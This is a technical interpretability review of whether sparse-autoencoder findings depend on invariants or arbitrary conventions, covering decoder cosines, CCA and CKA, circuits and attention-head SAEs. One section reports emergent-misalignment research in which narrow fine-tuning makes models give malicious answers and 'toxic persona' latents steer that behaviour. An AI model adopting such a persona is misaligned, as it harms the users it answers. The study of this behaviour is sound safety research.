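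Lengths are harder to compare because residual stream vectors usually grow with depth. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations separately before training, so their column lengths are relative to the length of a typical vector at that layer. They found that most features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it.

Some of the weakening in later layers could come from the normalisation. If an early layer writes a feature into the stream and later layers don't change it, its absolute length stays the same, but its normalised length halves if the average vector doubles in length. The normalised length is probably more useful for predicting what the next layer will respond to, since RMSNorm also divides by the length of the whole vector. Finding out whether a later layer erased a feature also requires the absolute length.

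Lindsey and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP layer and on the vector that the layer adds. The relative column lengths formed three clear groups, which they interpreted as features present only before the layer, features present in both places and newly computed features. Minder and colleagues later showed that a similar three-way pattern between base and chat models was largely a product of the L1 penalty. The crosscoder for the MLP layer used the same kind of penalty, so its groups need to be checked for the same effect.

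### Comparing separately trained models

Two models trained from different random weights do not share a coordinate system. We could rotate one model's coordinates at random without changing its behaviour, and the cosine between a feature from each model would then usually be close to zero. Researchers therefore compare how the models respond to the same inputs.

To compare individual latents, researchers can run the same text through both models and correlate the activations. The correlation between two latents doesn't depend on the direction or length of their decoder columns, so it stays the same under every change discussed so far, as long as each SAE is transformed along with its host model. It doesn't measure what the latents do, so two latents that fire on the same tokens have a correlation near 1 even if one strongly affects the output and the other has no effect. The correlation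 also depends on the text. Latents for "Paris" and "France" may correlate strongly in travel articles and weakly in sports reports.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares whole layers. Suppose the rows of X hold one model's activations on n inputs and the rows of Y hold the other model's activations on the same n inputs, with each column shifted to have an average of zero. CCA finds a weighted sum of the columns of X and a weighted sum of the columns of Y that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Because CCA allows any weights, applying an invertible linear map to either model's activations leaves the correlations unchanged.

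Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the dot products between every pair of inputs in each model. In its linear form it is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors:

CKA = Σ (XXᵀ)_ij·(YYᵀ)_ij / (‖XXᵀ‖·‖YYᵀ‖)

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs i and j. Rotating either model or changing its overall scale leaves CKA the same, but stretching does not. These are exactly the changes that the residual stream allows.

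CCA and CKA can disagree sharply. Suppose s, t and u are uncorrelated features with variance 1, and three models store them in two coordinates.

| Comparison | Average canonical correlation | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| (s, t) with (10s, t) | 1 | 0.71 |
| (10s, t) with (10s, u) | 0.5 | 0.9999 |

The models in the first row contain the same information, but CKA is only 0.71 because they weight s differently. The models in the second row share only one of their two features, but CKA is almost 1 because s accounts for nearly all the variance. Massive activations could have the same effect in language models, by making CKA depend mostly on one direction. CCA has the opposite weakness, since it counts a low-variance direction as much as a high-variance one.

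CCA also needs many inputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* cites a result by Kornblith and co-authors about activations with at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. If the activations on those inputs are linearly independent, some weighted sum of the columns of X can match any pattern across the inputs. Every canonical correlation is then 1, even between a trained model and one with random weights. For example, 1,000 inputs would be too few to compare activations with 4,096 coordinates. A variant called SVCCA reduces this problem by first discarding directions with little variance, but its result then depends on how the space is stretched.

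CKA can also be sensitive to differences that don't matter to the computation. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four ReLU neurons that represent an angle. If the neurons respond most strongly to 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the activations for inputs at 0 and 90 degrees are perpendicular. If we shift all four preferred angles by 45 degrees, the dot product of those two activations becomes 0.5. A linear readout can recover the angle equally well in both cases, but no rotation turns one set of activations into the other. A circular feature covered by several SAE latents could cause the same problem when researchers compare codes.

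*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that the truth of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that separately trained models converge on a common representation of the world, depends on which differences between representations one ignores. If any invertible map is allowed, models can appear to agree only because too few inputs were compared. Models of different widths will generally fail to match if all distances must be equal. Existing tests mostly ignore rotations and overall scale.

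In the table, "separate changes" means changing one model but not the other, and transforming the SAE or crosscoder to match.

| Comparison | Separate changes that leave it the same | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of decoder columns | Overall scale | Column length; when the latents fire |
| Correlation of latent activations | Any invertible map | Direction and size of contributions; effects on the output |
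| Crosscoder length ratio, Δ | Rotation | Direction in each model |
| Latent scaling | None | Parts of the base activation that do not lie along the chat column |
| CCA | Any invertible map | Angles, lengths and each direction's share of the variance |
| Linear CKA | Rotation; overall scale | Most differences in directions with little variance |

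## Which published findings depend on quantities the data do not fix?

Published findings about SAE features fall into three groups. Some rest on an invariant, so no exact rewriting of the SAE or the host model can change them. Others use a convention to choose candidate latents, then test them by editing the host model's activations. The rest depend on a convention throughout, so a researcher who wrote the same model in a different but equivalent form could reach a different conclusion.

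Few researchers have checked published results in this way. Sweeney rewrote the models behind four kinds of analysis that name individual coordinates, including one that locates "knowledge neurons" in BERT. This changed which coordinates the analyses named without changing the models' behaviour. None of the four used an SAE, so the verdicts on SAE studies are inferences from the mathematics. They also assume that we transform the SAE along with the host model. Training a new SAE is a separate test, and several findings are more sensitive to it.

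### Neighbourhoods and clamping in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained three ReLU SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They scaled all residual-stream activations by a single number so that their average squared length equalled the number of coordinates, and they used z_i·‖d_i‖ as the activation of latent i.

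"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports that latents whose decoder vectors have high cosine similarity have related meanings. The nearest neighbours of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and latents for tourist attractions in other countries are further still.

For a given SAE, the neighbourhoods in this finding depend on cosines, which are invariant because the residual stream allows only rotations and one overall scale. Cain's experiments replaced some nearest neighbours without changing the network's predictions, but they did so by stretching the activations in a way the residual stream does not allow.

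A latent's neighbourhood depends on the size of the SAE. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest. Nearby latents can have related meanings in all three SAEs, but a claim about which latent is nearest, or how many lie within a certain angle, applies to only one.

Firing patterns can define neighbourhoods without using angles. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compared five measures of similarity on latents from known groups, such as days of the week and colours. Conditional co-activation and Ising couplings separated the groups most clearly. Ising couplings, which come from statistical physics, estimate how strongly two latents tend to fire together once the other latents are taken into account. Another option would be to compare how the output changes when each latent is removed. Hoang and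 colleagues have measured these changes for one latent at a time.

Templeton and colleagues also clamped latents, meaning they held an activation at a chosen value while the model ran. The model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent for the bridge was clamped at ten times its maximum. It predicted an error message for correct code when a latent for code errors was clamped at three times its maximum. Clamping tests a latent's effect directly, and it doesn't depend on the scale convention because rescaling the latent doesn't change the clamped contribution. The multiples are harder to compare between latents because each maximum depends on the texts searched. Reporting the length of the edit relative to a typical activation would make strengths comparable.

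Templeton and colleagues found that for 82% of a random sample of latents in the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. Rescaling a neuron by a positive factor doesn't change its correlations, so this result doesn't depend on how the neurons are scaled. Templeton and colleagues also found no strong correlations between latents and individual coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the host model would change those correlations, so this second result describes only the coordinates in which Anthropic stored the model.

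### Crystals, lobes and the shape of the dictionary

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for geometric structure in Gemma-2-2B and in SAEs trained on its residual stream. At the smallest scale, they searched for "crystals", sets of four vectors that form a parallelogram or trapezoid. In the classic example, the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen". They computed the differences between all pairs of vectors and grouped similar differences with K-means clustering.

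An exact parallelogram remains a parallelogram under any invertible linear map M, even one that changes angles, because b − a = d − c implies M(b − a) = M(d − c). But rescaling the latents separately can break it. For example, if four latents have decoder columns (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2), the steps from the first to the second and from the third to the fourth are both (1, 1). If we rescale every column to length 1, the two steps become (−0.11, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.11), which are 117 degrees apart.

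The search among decoder columns found mostly noise. Li and colleagues attribute this to "distractor" directions, which represent irrelevant properties such as word length. The scale convention is another possible reason, since unit-length columns would hide a parallelogram like the one above. Li and colleagues did not try a search that avoids this problem, which would look for four columns that are close to linearly dependent, with the signs that a parallelogram requires. Rescaling and stretching do not affect exact dependence, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, four unrelated directions are almost never close to dependent.

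The crystals were clearer in the host model's own activations for single words. These vectors cannot be rescaled one at a time, so the objection doesn't apply to them. The crystals appeared after linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds the projection that best separates labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. If we scale the result so that the spread within groups is 1, stretching the original space doesn't change it. However, LDA uses the labels, so it would tighten the clusters somewhat even if the relations had no special geometry. Testing on word pairs left out of the fit would show how much of the improvement is real.

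At a larger scale, Li and colleagues found "lobes", groups of latents that fire in the same passages and also have similar decoder directions. They ran a layer-12 SAE with about 16,000 latents on 50,000 documents, and counted two latents as co-occurring if both had an activation above 1 within the same block of 256 tokens. Clustering the latents by co-occurrence produced lobes including one for code and mathematics. These clusters agreed with clusters based on decoder cosine 954 standard deviations more than shuffled labels did.

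The cutoff of 1 is a convention, and even with unit-length columns, doubling the whole residual stream would push more activations above it. Counting every non-zero activation would remove this dependence and seems unlikely to overturn such a strong result. The cause of the agreement is a more serious question. Comparing against shuffled labels rules out chance, but it does not test whether an SAE trained on a host model with random weights would also have lobes.

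At the largest scale, Li and colleagues treated the decoder columns as a cloud of points and measured its variance in different directions. The variances fall off as a power law, most steeply in the middle of the model, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12, −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. Rotating the space doesn't change these slopes. But every latent counts as one point, however often it fires, so a concept that splits into eleven latents counts eleven times. The slopes therefore depend on how the SAE divides up the activations.

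Li and colleagues gave all columns equal weight. A better version of their analysis would weight each column by the latent's average squared activation. The result would then stay the same if a latent were rescaled, or replaced with several latents that share its direction and fire on different inputs.

### Latents that fine-tuning makes more active

Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect health advice, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for latents responsible for it in GPT-4o. They used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active at a time, trained on the middle layer's residual stream.

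They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by the increase in average activation. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents, kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, and adjusted the steering strength for each so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. Steering with the ten latents that remained made the original model misaligned, and steering against them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

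The ranking depends on a convention, because it compares average activations between latents. Rescaling the residual stream would not affect the steering, however, because Wang and colleagues measured its strength relative to the typical size of an activation at that layer. The claim that these ten latents can cause misalignment is based on the steering, which is a causal test.

Wang and colleagues steered with only the 1,000 top-ranked latents, about 0.05% of the dictionary, so the steering test would have missed any stronger latents that the ranking left out. The final ten ranked between 10th and 573rd by size of increase. When the researchers ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, two of the ten fell outside the top 1,000.

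Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model and each of three subjects, they compared misaligned and harmless fine-tuned versions and took the 200 latents whose activation differed most in each direction. They chose about 30 latents from these by reading their descriptions. A fifth of the chosen latents produced misalignment when used for steering. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

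A latent's place in the ranking did not correlate with its steering effect. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random latents from the same lists. At the best coherent strength, the random latents averaged misalignment rates of 0.06–0.20%, against 2.22–4.63% for the latents chosen by description. Choosing latents by description therefore helped much more than the exact ranking did. All these latents came from the lists, so the comparison doesn't show whether a large change in activation distinguishes useful latents from the rest of the dictionary. Steering with random latents from outside the lists would test that.

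*BLOCK-EM* (2026) also starts from changes in activation on the 44 prompts and then filters the candidates for causal relevance. Attribution is an invariant alternative for the first step, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing have used it to find latents for steering.

Some other claims about these latents do not depend on comparing one latent with another. The strongest of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, responds to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play an unethical character. Its peak activation was higher on a random prompt of this kind than on a random ordinary prompt about 96% of the time. Rescaling the latent would not change that figure.

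### Descriptions written from top examples

Most labels for latents come from a person or a language model summarising the texts that activate each latent most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 texts for each latent. The order of texts within one latent doesn't depend on the scale convention or the host model's coordinates, so these labels are based on an invariant.

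So does a test of whether a description fits strong activations better than weak ones. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activating texts for each of four latents on a scale from 0 to 3. The texts with strong activations all matched the description well, while weaker activations were less specific. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent also fires weakly on similar bridges and other monuments.

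The choice of texts matters more than the choice of coordinates. On web pages, the toxic persona latent responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, while on chat logs it responds most to jailbreak prompts and passages that users have flagged as offensive. Wang and colleagues used both sources, but someone with only one might have described the latent much more narrowly.

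The SAE's input normalisation can also reorder the texts. Suppose one token's activation vector has length 50 and a component of 30 along a latent's encoder direction, while another's has length 3,000 and a component of 60. With one scale factor for the whole dataset, the second token ranks first. With each vector scaled to length 1, the components become 0.6 and 0.02, and the first token ranks first. These would be two different SAEs with no exact symmetry between them, but their users might describe the "same" feature differently.

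Lamsiyah and colleagues regard a label as weak evidence if only selected activating examples support it. They ask for predictions on unseen texts, including difficult cases where the latent should not activate, and for checks that the description doesn't fit unrelated latents equally well. Paulo and Belrose tested descriptions on 100 texts that activated each latent and 100 that didn't, and the average score was 0.72. They also found well-described latents that other training runs did not reproduce, so a good score does not mean the latent is unique.

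### Circuits between latents

A circuit is a proposed chain of steps by which a model produces an answer. Templeton and colleagues looked for such steps in how a model completes the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They calculated each latent's attribution to the difference between the scores for "Sacramento" and "Albany", then removed each active latent to measure its actual effect. The five latents with the largest effects represent Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

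Most of these latents would have been hard to find by activation alone. The Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation, and the California latent 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the method found no interesting intermediate steps. The scores are invariant, as is the difference between two logits.

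A full circuit also needs connections between latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe sparse feature circuits, a method by Marks and co-authors that includes the SAE's reconstruction errors as separate nodes, so the circuit also accounts for what the SAE does not capture. Attribution graphs show similar connections for a single prompt.

Whether the strength of a connection is invariant depends on its definition. The simplest measure is the effect of a source latent s on the activation of a later latent t:

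z_s·d_sᵀ∇z_t

Rescaling the source feature does not change the connection strength, because z_s and d_s scale by inverse factors. But multiplying the target's encoder row and bias by 10 multiplies the strength by 10. If the connection into one target has strength 2 and the connection into another has strength 5, rescaling the first target this way raises its strength to 20 and reverses their order. A researcher who keeps only connections above a fixed cutoff would then draw a different circuit.

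Multiplying a connection's score by ∂L/∂z_t, the effect of the target on the output L, removes the dependence on scale. If this derivative is 0.3 before rescaling, it becomes 0.03 afterwards, so the product is 0.6 in both cases. Dividing each connection's score by the target's activation also works. Attribution scores for latents therefore do not depend on how the SAE is written, but scores for connections do unless they are suitably defined. Even then, Lamsiyah and colleagues treat connection scores as a way to select candidates, which researchers still have to test by intervention.

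### SAEs that read attention heads

Some SAEs read the outputs of all the attention heads in a layer, joined into one vector, before the output matrix W_O maps them back to the residual stream. We can apply a different invertible map to each head's section of this vector without changing the model's output, as long as we adjust W_O to compensate. The cosines between decoder columns are therefore arbitrary, unlike in the residual stream.

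The same problem affects attempts to assign latents to heads. If a decoder column has a section of length 3 for head 1 and a section of length 1 for head 2, head 1 seems to account for 75% of the latent. Multiplying head 2's value matrix by 6 and dividing its part of W_O by 6 doesn't change the function the model computes, but the second section now has length 6, and head 2 seems to account for 67%.

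A remedy is to multiply each section by its part of W_O before measuring it. This gives the vector that the latent contributes to the residual stream through that head. The vector stays the same under any map applied to the head's values, because the change in W_O cancels the map. Lengths in the residual stream share one overall scale, which cancels when we calculate percentages.

This corrects the measurements but not the training, because an SAE that minimises squared error on the joined vector gives more weight to heads with large values. Retraining it after the rewrite could therefore produce different latents. Training on the attention layer's output after W_O avoids this problem, but the SAE's input then no longer separates the contributions of each head. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Kissane and co-authors on attention-output features as a testbed for circuit claims. Repeating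 such work with rescaled heads would not require a new host model.

### Features that appear in several models

Researchers also claim that different models learn the same features. In all four models studied by Vetter and colleagues, misaligned fine-tuning strengthened latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened latents for refusals and safety guidance. They describe the strongest latent in Gemma 3 27B as similar to the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o.

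This comparison relies on descriptions and the effects of steering rather than angles between models, so changing one model's coordinate system would not affect it. But it is informal, which weakens it. "Manipulation" could describe latents that fire on quite different texts, and the researchers chose which latents to compare partly by their descriptions.

A stricter test that is still invariant would correlate the latents' activations on the same documents. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the latents that cause misalignment, so most of the data for this test already exists. The models split text into tokens differently, so the comparison would have to use whole documents. A universality claim based on decoder cosines would be much weaker unless someone first aligned the models' coordinates.

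### Are latents a model's true units?

Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let researchers verify safety properties such as "a model will never lie". Such verification would require a complete list of features and a unique way of dividing the activations into them.

Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tests both requirements. To test completeness, Leask inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some can replace similar latents in the smaller SAE, but others improve its reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE lacked information. To test whether latents are indivisible, Leask trains a second SAE on the decoder columns of the first. The first SAE's latents are often combinations of latents like those in a smaller SAE.

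For SAEs on the residual stream, neither test depends on the host model's coordinates, because rotation preserves reconstruction error. But the second test depends on the lengths of the decoder columns, because an SAE trained on columns of different lengths would fit the long ones more closely. Setting every column to length 1 gives them equal weight.

The first test is more decisive. In the toy dictionary, d3 = 0.6·d1 + 0.8·d2, so an SAE trained on the columns could describe d3 as a combination of the other two, even though the host model might use d3 as a single unit. To check, a researcher could add 0.6·d1 and 0.8·d2 to the activations in separate runs and compare the sum of the two effects with the effect of adding d3. A large difference would suggest that later layers respond specifically to the combination. This test is invariant, but Leask's method uses only the columns.

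Templeton and colleagues provide separate evidence that the list is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. They examined only the five most active latents for each borough, so the true share may be higher. Across several categories, a concept had about a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The largest SAE had about 12 million live latents. By this estimate, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion.

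Which concepts count as units therefore depends on the number of latents the researcher chose and, according to the seed studies, on the random starting weights. The claim that one SAE finds a model's true units depends on these choices. More modest claims are easier to defend, such as those about latents that recur across seeds and sizes, or about subspaces that recur when individual latents do not. Gerasimov and colleagues tested both kinds of recurrence across seeds on GPT-2. Leask accepts that SAEs can still be useful without finding unique units, as do Paulo and Belrose.

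### When a trained model's own coordinates carry information

A researcher whose finding depends on a convention could reasonably reply that training produced these particular weights. The weights may therefore reflect something real about the model, even though other weights would compute the same function.

In some cases training may even remove the freedom. Suppose training adds a penalty on the squared size of all weights. Rewriting a head's values with an invertible matrix A leaves the output unchanged but changes the penalty to

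‖A·W_V‖² + ‖W_O·A⁻¹‖²

This depends on A only through AᵀA, and exactly one AᵀA minimises it if both weight matrices have full rank. Matrices with the same AᵀA differ only by a rotation, which preserves angles, so a model at this minimum would have well-defined cosines between value vectors. Separate penalties similarly fix the cosines in the recommender systems that Steck and colleagues studied.

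At the minimum, W_V·W_Vᵀ equals W_Oᵀ·W_O, so anyone with a model's weights can check how close the two products are. In many models they probably won't be exactly equal, because AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding a penalty to the loss, and because training stops early.

Arbitrary coordinates can carry information. Sweeney used activations to match the coordinates of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with those of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a further-trained version of it, and every coordinate matched the one in the same position. The same was true of 91.5% of coordinates for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a close relative, but only 0.2% for Qwen2-1.5B, which came from a separate training run. A rotation would erase this evidence of ancestry without changing what the model does. The positions reflect the model's history, which can be useful for comparing a model with its fine-tuned versions,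 but they reveal little about its computation.

Weaker evidence suggests that some coordinates have similar roles in separately trained models. Sweeney matched the 896 coordinates of Qwen2-0.5B with those of Qwen2.5-0.5B on three kinds of text, and 28 had the same partner and relative sign on all three. Ten of these pairs had opposite signs. When Sweeney pushed the two coordinates in each of these ten pairs in opposite directions, the changes in the two models' outputs had an average correlation of 0.185, compared with −0.010 when he pushed them in the same direction. If training treated all directions alike, we would not expect individual coordinates to match across runs. But the correlations are small, and about 97% of the coordinates failed the matching test.

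Vetter and colleagues found that ranking features by the size of their change in activation did not predict the effect of steering, even though the four models they studied had their original weights and the SAEs were in their usual units.

Researchers could test directly whether the trained coordinates predict something invariant better than equivalent coordinates do. For an SAE trained on one head's values, they could calculate how well the cosines between latents predict which latents fire together, or which have similar effects when removed. They could then repeat the calculation after applying many random invertible maps to the values, adjusting W_O each time to keep the model's outputs the same. This would give a range of scores to compare with the original.

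If the original weights scored higher than nearly all the others, and did so again in models trained from new seeds, their geometry would carry information. If they scored about average, their cosines would be no more informative than those from the other weights. The comparison should also include whitened coordinates. If whitened cosines predicted just as well, researchers could use them without trusting the stored weights.

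### Findings, verdicts and remedies

The SAEs take the residual stream as input unless the table lists another site. "Convention, then test" means that the study used a convention to select the latents and then an intervention to test them.

| Finding | Quantity | Verdict | Remedy or further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related latents point in similar directions (Templeton and colleagues) | Decoder cosine | Invariant for a given SAE | Group latents by co-firing, as others have done on different SAEs; compare SAE sizes |
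| Clamping a latent changes behaviour (Templeton and colleagues) | Multiple of the latent's own maximum | Invariant | Report the length of the edit relative to a typical activation |
| Word activations form parallelograms (Li and colleagues) | Differences between host activations after LDA | Invariant | Test on new word pairs |
| Decoder columns form few clear parallelograms (Li and colleagues) | Differences between columns | Convention | Search for nearly dependent sets of four columns; not yet run |
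| Latents that fire together point in similar directions (Li and colleagues) | Co-occurrence above an activation of 1; decoder cosine | Invariant apart from the cutoff | Count every non-zero activation |
| The dictionary's variances follow a power law (Li and colleagues) | Covariance of columns, each counted once | Convention | Weight columns by average squared activation; not yet run |
| A few latents control emergent misalignment (Wang and colleagues) | Increase in average activation, then steering | Convention, then test | Rank by attribution, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did; sample latents outside the top 1,000 |
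| Automatic descriptions fit latents | Order of texts within one latent | Invariant | Use several sources of text and test on unseen examples |
| Latents form circuits | Attribution of latents; strength of connections | Invariant for latents; convention for unadjusted connections | Measure connections by their effect on the output |
| Latents belong to particular attention heads (joined head outputs) | Lengths of column sections; decoder cosine | Convention | Multiply each section by its part of W_O |
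| Different models share persona features (Vetter and colleagues) | Descriptions and effects of steering | Invariant, but informal | Correlate activations on the same documents |
| SAEs find a model's true units | Latents of one trained SAE | Convention | Report latents or subspaces that recur across seeds, as Gerasimov and colleagues did on GPT-2, and across sizes |
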